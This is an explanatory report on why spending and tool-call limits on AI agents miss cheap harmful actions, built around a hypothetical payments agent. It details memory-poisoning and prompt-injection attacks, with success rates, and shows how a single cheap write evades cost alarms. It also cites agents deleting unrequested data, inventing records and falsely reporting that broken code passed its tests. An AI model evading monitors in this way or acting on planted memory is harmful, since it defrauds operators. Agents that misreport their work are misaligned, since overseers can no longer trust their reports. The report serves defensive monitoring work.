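# Monitoring AI agents for cheap but harmful changes that spending limits miss

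## What an AI agent spends and what it changes

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until it finishes a task. Software firms use agents to edit code, and other businesses use them to answer customers or process invoices. Every turn of the loop costs money, so operators commonly limit the dollars, minutes, calls, or tokens an agent may use. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Such a limit stops an agent that would otherwise run all night without making progress. It is much less effective against an agent that deletes a storage volume or saves a false note to its own memory, because either action can cost less than a cent. This gap between what an agent spends and what it changes comes from how agents work and how providers charge for them.

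### How the loop works

A language model on its own only produces text. Programmers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with ordinary code called the harness. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word for all the code that runs between one model call and the next. That code builds the prompt, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, shortens the conversation when it gets too long, and reads and writes memory.

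*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model then either writes a final answer, which ends the loop, or outputs a tool call, which is a single request to run a function such as a search, a file write or a payment. The harness runs the function, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model, which responds again. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions of everyday coding work from 43 developers, in which the agents averaged 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls per user request.

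The model can reach a file or a bank account only through requests that the harness carries out. In the programmer Simon Willison's example of a weather lookup, the model writes the name of a function and a city, and the harness finds that request in the reply, runs the function and returns the forecast. The harness handles a request to wipe a database the same way unless somebody has written code to treat it differently. Codex, for instance, puts a sandbox around its built-in shell tool to restrict which files and networks a command can reach. Bolin notes that the sandbox does not cover tools from outside servers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

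### Where state lives

State is everything that persists after a step and can affect later steps. Shah and Kathrotia sort it into four stores: the working context, the session history, persistent memory and the environment.

The example here is a hypothetical company whose agent pays its suppliers. The agent works through 10,000 sessions a day, each about an invoice or a supplier's query, and makes 12 model calls per session. It keeps notes on suppliers in a memory that all sessions share.

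| Store | What it holds | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Working context | The prompt for the next model call | The harness adds the text of an invoice the agent has opened |
| Session history | The full transcript of one session, outside the prompt | The harness cuts three failed steps before a retry |
| Persistent memory | Notes that one session writes and later sessions read | The agent saves a note that a supplier wants an order number on every payment |
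| Environment | Files, databases, the bank, other companies' systems | The agent pays an invoice |

An agent's working context is short-lived. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, begins each session with an empty context, and only instruction files and the agent's own notes carry knowledge over from earlier sessions, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. The context can also change within a session without any tool call. When it grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which can omit an instruction such as "never pay a new account without asking". In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the summarisers kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had set.

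Persistent memory in Anthropic's *Memory tool* is a directory of text files. The model asks to create, edit or delete a file, and the operator's application makes the change, as with any other tool call. Anthropic's interface also adds an instruction to the prompt that tells the model to look at its memory directory before doing anything else. Later sessions that share the directory therefore find whatever earlier sessions left there when they start work.

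*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, counts not only notes as persistent state but also permissions, saved credentials, lists of open commitments, and the conditions that make an agent start by itself. A stored preference can set the default values an agent uses when it calls a tool, and a saved credential can keep granting access after the user meant it to lapse. Ding and colleagues argue that if an agent forgets everything between tasks, an operator can mostly check one session at a time, because the agent behaves well if the prompt is clean and the calls are authorised. But an agent with memory can get a clean prompt from its user, make only authorised calls, and still act on something false that was stored in an earlier session.

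### Reading, changing and undoing

A state change is an action that alters state, as opposed to one that only reads it. In Anthropic's memory tool, the `view` command reads, while `create`, `str_replace`, `insert`, `rename` and `delete` change state. Using `delete` on a directory also removes everything inside it. A read has an effect too, since its result joins the working context and can influence the next call. But that effect ends with the session unless the agent does something more, so operators reasonably treat reads and state changes differently.

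A tool's name often does not show which kind a call is. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, both Claude Code and Codex most often used the tool that executes commands. That tool can list a folder's contents or erase them, and finding out which happened requires checking the call's arguments or the folder.

The important difference between changes is whether anyone can reverse them. In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, a working paper on insuring agents one action at a time, Chen (2026) defines which actions need a price. An action needs one if it alters an outside system named in the insurance contract, compared with doing nothing, and the agent alone cannot reverse the alteration freely and at once, within time and cost limits that the contract also sets. Chen's examples include payments, sent emails, database writes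 and code deployments, but explicitly exclude the model's internal reasoning. Chen pairs each risky action with a milder one that serves the same intent, such as drafting a payment for someone to approve instead of paying the invoice.

The words "the agent alone" and "within limits" matter because reversibility depends on the surroundings as much as on the action. An operator with an hour-old backup can restore a deleted folder, but without a backup its contents may be lost for good. Reversibility also depends on timing. On the day the agent writes a false note to memory, a single `delete` removes it. Once another session has sent money because of that note, deleting the note doesn't recover the money. Shah and Kathrotia make a similar point about transcripts, noting that removing a step from the prompt doesn't undo a file write or a request that has already gone out. Finer scales of reversibility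 exist, and they belong with the ranking of changes.

### What the bill measures

Model providers charge mostly for tokens, though Chen warns that "agent actions are not tokens." Anthropic's *Pricing* page, which puts a token at roughly three-quarters of an English word, illustrates the general scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Because successive prompts in a session begin with the same text, the provider can store its work on that text and reuse it, which is called caching. Storing text for five minutes costs $2.50 per million tokens, and each later read costs $0.20 per million.

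A few tools carry their own fee. Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 web searches and $0.08 for each hour an agent runs on its hosted service. Tools that the operator runs, which would include the invented company's payment function and memory, add no charge beyond the tokens in the request and the result.

Most of the money goes on reading the same text again. If the first prompt has *p* tokens of stored text and each call adds *a* more, then over *n* calls the model re-reads

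*np* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens, and the second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Caching lowers the price of these repeats without reducing the tokens processed, according to *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cutting the cost of coding agents. When Zhu and colleagues priced their sessions at list rates, re-reading made up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2% and output only 11.2%. The median step re-read about 119,000 tokens, took in 875 new ones and wrote 214.

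Those sessions are all coding work, much of it by the researchers, and an agent that pays invoices will have shorter contexts. Prices also change, and cached text on Claude Opus 5.5 costs 5% of the input price, compared with 10% on the Claude models in the trace. Even so, a step with the three median lengths above would cost about 3 cents on Opus 5.5, and nearly three-quarters of that would still be for re-reading.

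In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached the same result by a different method. They ran eight models on 500 standard programming problems and broke down the costs of one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Re-reading was the largest cost in every phase of the work. In a single run that they followed round by round, the price jumped when an action such as exploring the code or running tests added a lot of new text to the context. Longer text raises the price, whether it comes from the agent or from a tool.

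For the invented payments agent, suppose each session starts with 15,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, already in the cache from earlier sessions. Each call adds 1,000 tokens of new input, and the model writes 200. On Sonnet 5.5 the bill for a 12-call session comes to about ten cents:

| Item | Tokens per session | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading cached text | 246,000 | $0.20 | $0.049 |
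| New input | 12,000 | $2.50 | $0.030 |
| Output | 2,400 | $10.00 | $0.024 |
| Total | | | $0.103 |

Running 10,000 sessions a day costs about $1,030. Within a session, the first call costs 0.75 cents and the twelfth 0.97 cents, only because the model has more text to re-read by the twelfth. Whether the call looks up an address or sends a payment doesn't affect the cost. A call that pays $40,000 costs slightly more than one that pays $40, because the model provider charges only for text and the larger amount has a few more digits.

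### The wrong bank account

The invented agent saves a 25-word note to the shared memory that gives the wrong bank account for a supplier. Someone may have planted the error with a forged email, an attack known as memory poisoning, or the agent may have misread a genuine email. Some days later, in another session, the agent opens a $40,000 invoice from that supplier, reads the notes as its instructions require, and pays the account listed there.

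The note's 25 words are about 33 tokens, which cost three hundredths of a cent to write. The whole call that saved it cost just under a cent, like every other call that day. Anthropic estimates that a large page of documentation is 25,000 tokens. If the agent had opened one by mistake, reading it would have cost 6 cents, nearly 190 times as much as writing the note's text. When Bai and colleagues ran the same model four times on the same problem, on average the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest. If the payments agent varies even a tenth as much, its sessions differ by about a cent through ordinary variation that no one would investigate.

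The session in which the company lost the money would also have seemed normal. The agent made its 12 calls and used the payment tool once, for the purpose the company had given it. The invoice was genuine and the company owed the $40,000 that the agent paid, so only the destination was wrong.

This agent's operator has the daily bill, each session's token count and running time, the number of calls to each tool, an error log, and the total amount sent in payments. Which of these would have shown the bad note?

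## What spending and tool-use limits catch, and what they miss

None of the operator's numbers would have shown the bad note, because the call that saved it cost little and succeeded, and both sessions looked ordinary. An operator can set tighter limits and faster alarms on these same numbers. Vendors offer many kinds, which differ mainly in what they count and when they check it.

### Limits in use

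The most direct limit is a cap on what one session may spend. According to Docker's *Budget*, a documentation page for the company's agent tool, an operator can cap the money, tokens or working time a session uses, but sessions have no cap by default. Agents that work together can share one budget, so that a session can't spend more by starting more helpers. A model without a listed price, such as a self-hosted one, adds nothing to the money total. Each new session starts with a fresh budget. In the example of the false bank account, the agent saved the note in one session and made the payment in another, so no single session's budget covered both.

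Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends using several limits at once. Its *Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* sets a limit on each cycle of the agent's loop to catch single runaway cycles, a limit per task to catch heavy work on one request, and a limit per day to catch high use that lasts for hours. AWS advises operators to enforce these limits outside the loop, so that a manipulated prompt can't make the agent ignore them. It also suggests slowing an agent down as the daily budget runs low, because an abrupt stop would interrupt legitimate work.

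The same guidance recommends ending a session after a set number of iterations and capping its tool calls. AWS's reason is cost, since a tool call may carry an outside fee and its result adds tokens to the prompt. But counting steps is a poor way to control cost. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) ran a looping agent under a cap of about half a cent on models from three providers. The built-in step limits of three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, let spending reach nearly 14 times that cap in the worst case, because steps vary in length.

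Caps on memory growth also exist to save money. AWS recommends limiting how fast the context grows, and summarising it when it nears the model's maximum, to reduce the cost of re-reading it. These caps are based only on size, so they miss an edit that replaces a correct account number with a wrong one of the same length. Summarising can also cause harm if it drops a user's constraints.

Unlike a ceiling, an alarm alerts someone and leaves the agent running. AWS's *Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* suggests four starting thresholds. The last column below applies each threshold separately to the invented payments agent, using the prices and session lengths from its ten-cent bill.

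| What the alarm measures | Suggested threshold | What the agent could do without reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in a session | 5 times the average | Make 25 extra calls in one session |
| Rate of tool calls | 3 times the usual rate | Save a false note in every session |
| Growth of stored memory | Doubling within an hour | Overwrite every supplier's account number |
| Cost of a workflow | 2 times the average | Make 9 extra calls, if one session counts as a workflow |

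AWS recommends software that learns the normal range of measures such as tokens per session and cost per completed task from two to four weeks of data. The software sends a warning when a value is two standard deviations from normal and a critical alert at three. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.) AWS warns that with less data, false alarms soon make a team lose confidence in the system.

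### When the check runs

Docker checks its budgets between turns and lets a turn that has started finish. Suppose the payments agent has a session cap of 12 cents and has spent 11.5. The harness finds the total below the cap and sends the next prompt. The model's reply requests a payment of $40,000. The harness makes the payment, then finds the session half a cent over the cap and ends it with a message naming the limit. The cap has worked as Docker describes, with an overshoot of one turn, but it has not prevented the payment.

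Any other action in that turn can also run before the limit takes effect. One reply can contain several tool calls, and the coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected averaged more tool calls than model calls. Docker's limit on working time also doesn't interrupt a tool that has already started. Khan found a similar delay in two tools that track dollars. They add up the cost after each model call returns, so they let through one call that exceeds the cap.

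An operator can keep an agent within its spending cap by estimating the most that the next call could cost and refusing the call if that amount would exceed what's left. Khan wrote a library that does this and tested it on a looping agent with a cap of two cents. Five existing ways of limiting agents went over the cap in all 30 of their runs, and the library never did. A four-line Python counter using the same estimate did equally well when there was only one agent. However, the library's default estimate sets aside four to six times what a call costs, so an agent near its cap may have to stop while it could still afford to continue.

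Microsoft describes ten policies in a blog post about TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agents. The policies run before a call, after a call or on a timer. TokenOps wraps the agent's tools as well as its model, so it can refuse a tool call before the tool runs. An early version gave two agents on the same job a $2 budget but tracked each agent's spending separately, so together they could have spent $4. Microsoft moved the count to one shared ledger. By default, each agent still reads a local copy of the total and updates the ledger just after a call, because reading the ledger every time would slow the agent down.

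Even the strictest of these checks only compares a cost with an allowance, and the false note is cheap enough to fit into almost any allowance. Microsoft acknowledges that "a cost cap can't tell a right answer from a wrong one." A limit can also stop the agent at a bad moment. If the harness ends the session after the payment but before the agent marks the invoice as paid, a later session may pay it again.

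Limits on a whole account tend to act even later. Microsoft points out that a monthly cap relies on a total that is complete only after the expensive run has finished. Morales reported in Tom's Hardware that a Google Cloud customer's bill reached $18,000 despite a $1,400 spending cap, after an attacker found a public key and sent 60,000 requests. Some monitors leave the decision to people. One design for Amazon's model service, described on AWS re:Post, proposes action but blocks nothing unless a team has turned on hard stops.

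AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* aims to detect runaway costs within minutes, rather than the days that billing data would take. That is too slow to stop a payment or a deletion, but it would have been fast enough for the false note, which another session didn't read until several days later. Even a slow alarm could have saved the $40,000 if something about the note had triggered it.

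### The overruns behind these limits

Operators adopted these limits because agents kept running up bills. Khan's paper includes the most careful record of this, a catalogue of 63 confirmed overruns between 2023 and April 2026. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects that had at least 1,000 GitHub stars and either offered some kind of budget setting or had an issue about runaway spending. Searches for words such as "budget", "recursion" and "infinite loop" produced 167 candidate issues, and Khan kept 110. These comprise the 63 overruns, 28 cases in which a maintainer acknowledged a missing or broken control, 14 requests for a control, and 5 borderline cases.

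A second person sorted the entries without seeing the first set of labels. The two raters agreed well on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's acknowledgement or a feature request, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.837 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). This supports the count of 63 only indirectly, because that count comes from a coarser grouping that doesn't correspond exactly to the four labels. The raters agreed less on what caused the overruns, with a kappa of 0.44, and Khan treats the eight proposed causes as exploratory. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, followed by failures to report costs properly, with 22.

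Most of the losses are modest. The largest Khan documents is about $2,150, lost by a single user, and another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code. Khan found no case where anyone prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it.

Khan looked for cost problems, so the catalogue shows that they recur across projects but not how common they are. To partly test for this bias, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without the budget filter and found candidate entries in 12, though only one person rated those entries. Neither sample allows a comparison with cheap but harmful changes. No one would have filed an issue with "runaway" in the title about an agent that quietly saved a wrong account number.

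Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a much more expensive loop, reported by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy. An accounting agent made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour, adding about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupting business transactions. That is roughly $3.30 per call, so a session cap of $100 would have ended the loop after about 30 calls. The $50,000 excludes any losses from the disrupted transactions.

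The same article describes a Mandiant security test in which an agent did harm without any such loop. The testers persuaded a company's internal assistant that it was taking part in an authorised exercise and gave it access to an outside GitHub repository they controlled, and the assistant copied sensitive code there. Managing code repositories was part of its job, and GitHub was on the company's list of approved sites. Copying a repository takes a few ordinary commands, and a budget large enough for the assistant's normal work would have covered them.

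Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* sorts incidents by the kind of damage they did. It lists 30 that disrupted services or physical systems, and 23 in which the damage stayed hidden, for example because an agent invented records or reported that broken code had passed its tests. The clearest pattern was coding agents deleting things nobody had told them to delete. Cyera sells data-security software, so it has an interest in such findings. Its counts don't measure frequency any better than Khan's, but they include harm that someone searching for high bills would probably miss.

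### Could a cost alarm find one bad write?

A rough calculation indicates how well an alarm on session cost could work. Suppose an operator pays $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, twice the Sonnet 5.5 prices, with no discount for cached text. A call with 20,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens then costs $0.083, and a 12-call session costs about $1.00.

Session costs vary, so we assume they follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of $0.40. That figure is a guess, but Bai and colleagues found a twofold gap across four runs of the same problem, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about a third of the average. Differences between invoices would add to the variation.

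Now let a harmful session contain one extra call, which saves the false note. The session costs $0.083 more than it otherwise would, and the shift in standard deviations is

*d* = 0.083 / 0.40 ≈ 0.21.

A common measure of a monitor is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random harmful case a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor 1. When the score is the session's cost,

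AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2) ≈ 0.56,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *x*. The √2 is there because the difference between two random sessions varies more than either session does.

To act on the score, the operator has to choose a threshold. Setting it 2.33 standard deviations above the average gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that 1% of harmless sessions exceed it. The detection rate, or the share of harmful sessions that exceed it, is

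1 − Φ(2.33 − 0.21) ≈ 1.7%.

Picking 1% of sessions at random would catch 1% of the harmful ones, so the alarm is only slightly better than random selection. If one of the payments agent's 10,000 daily sessions were harmful, the alarm would catch a harmful session about once every 59 days, and staff would investigate about 5,900 false alarms in that time. Using AWS's thresholds would not change this much. A threshold of two standard deviations would flag 3.7% of harmful sessions and 2.3% of harmless ones, and a threshold of three would flag 0.26% and 0.13%.

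Flagging the most expensive sessions is already the best rule that uses only a session's cost, because under these assumptions more expensive sessions are always more likely to be harmful. More realistic costs would probably make the result worse, since bills tend to have a long tail of expensive sessions. With a log-normal distribution of the same average and spread, the detection rate falls to about 1.3%. Caching makes little difference because it lowers the price of both the extra call and the whole session. With the ten-cent session and the same relative spread, the shift is 0.24 standard deviations and the detection rate is 1.8%.

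The assumption that matters most is the spread:

| Standard deviation of session cost | Shift from one extra call | AUROC | Harmful sessions caught with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| $0.20 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 2.8% |
| $0.10 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 6.7% |
| $0.04 | 2.08 | 0.93 | 40% |

If an agent follows nearly the same script every time, one extra call stands out, and the alarm in the last row is useful. An operator can also narrow the spread by comparing only sessions of the same type. But few agents are likely to be as regular as the last row requires, since operators use language models largely to handle cases that vary.

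All four rows also apply only when the harmful write is an extra call, but often it replaces a good one. If the agent reads a genuine email about a supplier's new account and saves the wrong number, it makes as many calls as it would have to save the right one. The shift is then zero and the AUROC is 0.5, however regular the agent is. The $40,000 payment was also a replacement, because the agent would have made one payment in that session anyway.

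### What tool-call records add

An operator who records each tool call has more information than one who tracks only the total cost. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested whether classifiers could recognise attacks from such records, with and without reading the calls' contents.

Most of the data came from RAS-Eval, a set of 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It includes 605 harmless sessions by eight models and 3,797 attacked sessions by one model, glm-4-flash. In about 82% of the attacks, the attacker altered both the arguments and the results of tool calls, and in the rest only one of the two. Zavrak also used ATBench, which has 502 harmless and 497 attacked sessions, typically with just two or three tool calls.

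One set of classifiers received only metadata about each call: the tool's name, the length of its response and a hash of its arguments. A hash is a number computed from a text that reveals nothing about the text's meaning. Another set received the content of the arguments and responses, which a small text-encoding model had turned into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. Each classifier judged whole sessions after they had ended.

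On RAS-Eval, a neural network using the metadata reached an AUROC of 0.64. With content, the same type of network reached 0.917, and all four types that Zavrak compared reached at least 0.89. XGBoost, an older method that combines many decision trees, did best with 0.975. Zavrak attributes the difference between metadata and content to the attacks, which mostly changed what the calls contained rather than which tools were called. The metadata result is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.106 over three runs, but the gap between 0.64 and 0.917 is more than twice that.

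These tests used tasks that were not in the classifiers' training data. Zavrak also tried the more usual method of dividing the sessions at random, which lets the same task appear in both training and testing. The metadata score then rose from 0.640 to 0.898, and one content score rose from 0.891 to 0.992. Zavrak concludes that the metadata classifier had largely memorised which tools go with which tasks. An operator who bought a monitor because of its score on a random split could expect about 0.9 and get 0.64 on new tasks.

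Detectors that read content also miss some attacks. On ATBench, the same neural network reached only 0.762 with content, and the best method reached 0.784. All the RAS-Eval attacks ran on one model, so the classifiers may have partly learned that model's writing style. Zavrak ruled this out for the metadata but could not for the content. The attacks most similar to the wrong bank account changed only the arguments of a call. In one test, the content classifier caught 37% of 57 such sessions, compared with 87% when the attacker had changed both arguments and results. Replacing a single file path or identifier barely changes the meaning of the text, and an account number is the same sort of detail. Detectors that read content therefore need separate tests on single-value changes.

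Zavrak's metadata didn't include dollars, token counts or running time, although response length is a rough substitute for some of the tokens. The 0.64 figure is therefore indirect evidence about cost alarms. Two studies that Zavrak cites are closer to direct evidence. Both used OpenTelemetry, a standard format for recording what running software does, and Microsoft notes that it has conventions for logging token counts. By Zavrak's account, one study trained a detector on 35,000 synthetic records of attacks, and the detector wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless data. The other used XGBoost with 16 features of each record to look for silent failures, and detected up to 98% of them.

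The second result is weak evidence for cheap monitoring, because a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, and Zavrak's summary doesn't include one for that study. The summary also doesn't separate token counts or timings from the other features. The case against cost thresholds therefore depends more on the arithmetic than on direct experiments. Operators can repeat that arithmetic with the average and spread of their own sessions.

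### Where limits work

Spending limits are good at preventing overspending. Microsoft compared agents with and without TokenOps in 27 trials on two agent systems. With TokenOps, average spending per run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4 cents, and the share of runs that succeeded within the spending cap rose from 67% to 96%. The trials were few and Microsoft was testing its own product, but the direction of the results is believable. One TokenOps policy stops a run when the same action keeps producing the same result, which can end a loop even when each step costs very little.

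Spending limits are also useful for catching stolen access. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (2026), attackers who broke into companies' cloud accounts to use their AI models sometimes ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. One network of hijacked computers made millions of model calls in about 24 hours before the owner revoked the stolen credentials. An alarm set at two or three times normal daily spending is well suited to catching an attack of that size.

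Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports a theft at METR, an AI research organisation. An attacker found an exposed dashboard and got an agent to reveal the key to METR's account with a model provider. The agent's answer would have cost almost nothing. The attacker then used the key for about three weeks and consumed credits that METR valued at about $600,000, or nearly $30,000 a day. A spending alarm would very likely have caught this use of the credits, but it had no realistic chance of catching the agent revealing the key.

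Usage data can also give hints about attacks that cost little. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends alerts for sudden jumps in the ratio of input to output tokens, which may indicate a prompt injection (instructions an attacker has hidden in text the agent reads) or an attempt to overload the system. It also recommends watching for odd sequences of tools, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service. The sequence of tools is more informative than total usage, but checking it would not have caught the false note, because reading an email and saving a note about it is normal for that agent.

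Harm that takes many calls is easier to find than harm that takes one. If the costs of the 10,000 daily sessions vary independently around $1.00, their total has a standard deviation of $40. One false note raises the total by 0.002 standard deviations, but 1,000 notes raise it by about 2, enough to reach the warning level. A cap on calls also limits how many harmful actions of any kind an agent can take in a session. An attacker who has to guess a password or try hundreds of wordings before one works will quickly reach that cap.

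The most useful limit against cheap harm is probably one on the number of calls to a single consequential tool. Suppose changing a supplier's bank account has its own tool, which the agent properly uses in one session out of 100. If the harness holds every call to that tool for a person to check, it interrupts 1% of harmless sessions, the same share as the cost alarm. But it holds every false account change, while the cost alarm holds only 1.7% of them. This works even when the agent makes the false change in place of a correct one. A person still has to check about 100 changes a day and recognise the wrong one. For an action the agent should never take alone, such as deleting a storage volume, the operator can set the limit to zero.

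A tool-use limit can prevent a harmful action only if calls are counted before the tool runs and the action has its own tool. Under a limit on a general command tool, listing a folder and erasing it would each count as one call. Limits also work less well when the agent often has a good reason to use the tool. The payments agent pays an invoice in most of its sessions, so the tightest workable limit is one payment per session. A $40 payment and a $40,000 payment would count the same under that limit, which is a reason to count possible loss instead of calls. The one-payment limit would have allowed the first payment to the false account but stopped a second in the same session.

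## How one cheap memory write causes lasting harm

A limit of one payment per session would protect the company only until the next session. The false note would still be in memory, and until someone corrected or removed it, the agent could pay the wrong account each time that supplier sent an invoice.

### From reading to acting

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that follows one bad entry over many sessions, describe an agent's memory with two operations. When session *t* ends, the memory system updates its store:

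*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, *τ*ₜ)

Here *M*ₜ₋₁ is the old store, *τ*ₜ is the record of what the agent read and did in the session, and *U* stands for any extracting, rewriting or merging the system does. Before the next session, the system searches the store for entries that suit the new request, *x*ₜ₊₁, and the harness adds them to the prompt:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *ρ*(*M*ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁)

The later session therefore contains the entry but not the email or web page behind it. Reviewed separately, the earlier session shows an agent taking a note, and the later one shows an agent following its own notes. This also happens when an agent saves notes with a tool partway through a session, as the payments agent does.

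*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent or its harness creates a memory entry. The agent may obey a direct instruction to remember something, including one that an outsider has put in a document. It may follow a standing instruction in its prompt to save whatever seems useful. The harness may condense a long session into memory when the context fills up or the session ends. Or the agent may turn a task it has just finished into a procedure for next time. In the last three cases, the model decides what matters and how to word it. Agents typically store the result without any check.

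Some memory systems store text as it arrived, some extract short facts from it, and others summarise it or link it to older notes. When a later request comes in, a search may pick the entries closest to it in meaning, a second model may choose them, or the harness may add every entry to the prompt. An entry does no harm until it is added to the prompt and the model relies on it.

Yang and colleagues give an example similar to the payments case. An email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the claim as a preference might forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

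### How often planted entries take hold

Researchers measure memory poisoning by planting entries and observing their effects. To cause harm, a planted entry has to be saved to memory, be retrieved in a later session and change what the agent does. A high success rate at one stage doesn't make harm likely if the entry usually fails at another.

Dash and colleagues tested two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, on 3,240 cases. In each case, they planted an entry in an email, a file, a web page or other material that the agent handled during an ordinary task. The entries included a made-up preference for skipping a login check and a false company rule about where to re-enter passwords. A judge model checked whether the entry had reached the agent's memory. The researchers then opened a new session with a related request and checked whether the agent's answer or action reflected the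 entry.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a false memory about the user stays unused until a later conversation makes it relevant. They tested six models in set-ups that imitated commercial assistants, using 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. Of these, 500 were designed to change how the assistant talked and 200 to change how it used tools, for example by making it upload exported files to an outside address.

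*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes the closest match to the wrong bank account, an attack called GhostWriter. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the claim, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Torres and colleagues filled the memory with a simulated working week, then tried 16 office scenarios on five memory systems, each with four models.

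In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 1,227 hand-checked cases. They report how often the planted content changed the final answer, a measure that combines all the stages.

| Test | Entry reached memory | Entry returned later | Entry changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | Not measured separately | 17% of saved entries |
| Hermes | 67% | Not measured separately | 65% of saved entries |
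| Sleeper poisoning of tool use, related request | 6.5% to 97%, by model | 94% to 98% | 60% to 89% of retrieved entries |
| GhostWriter | 98% on average | 57% to 100% | About 60% on average |
| MemPoison cases, no defences | Included in the last column | Included in the last column | 55% to 67% of all cases |

OpenClaw and Hermes both ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so much of the difference between them comes from how their memory is designed. Hermes saves more freely and puts its saved memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves an entry only if the agent searches for it. About 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes ended in changed behaviour, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results.

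The attack's success also depends on the model. In the tool-use cases of Pulipaka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 saved 97% of the planted memories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5%. But when the researchers put planted memories directly into Sonnet's memory, it acted on 60% of those that were retrieved with a related request. The full attack, from reading the document to acting on the memory, succeeded in 3% to 66% of related requests across models, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

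GhostWriter reached memory so often because most of the systems store whatever they receive. Its effect was weakest on ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks as examples to learn from rather than facts. A low rate doesn't always mean a system is safe. One combination of memory system and model followed the planted entry in only 42% of cases, partly because it struggled to carry out the user's request at all.

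Gao and colleagues found that the most obvious entries did the least damage. A single false record changed 45% of answers. Sets of records that looked harmless individually but misled the model in combination changed 52%, and entries that did nothing until a particular situation arose changed 77%. Checks that judge each entry alone as the agent saves it therefore miss many of the more damaging entries. When the researchers removed the planted records from the retrieved notes and reran corrupted cases, at least 89% of the answers became correct, which is strong evidence that the records had caused the errors.

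All these rates come from attacks that researchers designed to succeed, so they don't show how often poisoning happens in ordinary use. An older attack that Pulipaka and colleagues tried for comparison got its entry into memory less than 5% of the time on both GPT models. They also took some attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory and repeated them by hand on live products, where 24 of 25 worked on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These tests show that laboratory successes carry over to real products, but they are weak evidence of how often a new attack would work.

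Dash and colleagues note a limitation that may have shifted their rates in the other direction. For email, Slack and web pages, they put the planted text in the prompt, labeled it, and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. An agent that fetched the same text with a tool might have been less careful.

### Small chances that add up

A prompt injection that works only within its own session gets one chance. A stored entry gets another each time a relevant session begins. If an attacker's entry reaches memory with probability *w*, and each relevant session acts on a stored entry with probability *q*, the chance of at least one harmful action in *n* relevant sessions is

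*P* = *w*(1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ),

assuming that the sessions are independent and nobody removes the entry.

Of the attacks Dash and colleagues tested, the false bank account most resembles a made-up fact with no instruction attached. OpenClaw saved 8.3% of these entries and acted on 5.9% of those, so the chance of harm is 0.5% after one relevant session and 5.9% after 20. Hermes saved 64.5% and acted on 42% of those, so the chance is 27% after one session and 60% after five.

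Real sessions are probably not independent. An agent that ignores a note once may ignore it again for the same reason, so the chance of harm could rise more slowly than this. That chance still can't exceed *w*, so the rate at which false entries reach memory matters more the longer they stay there.

### When the memory already holds correct entries

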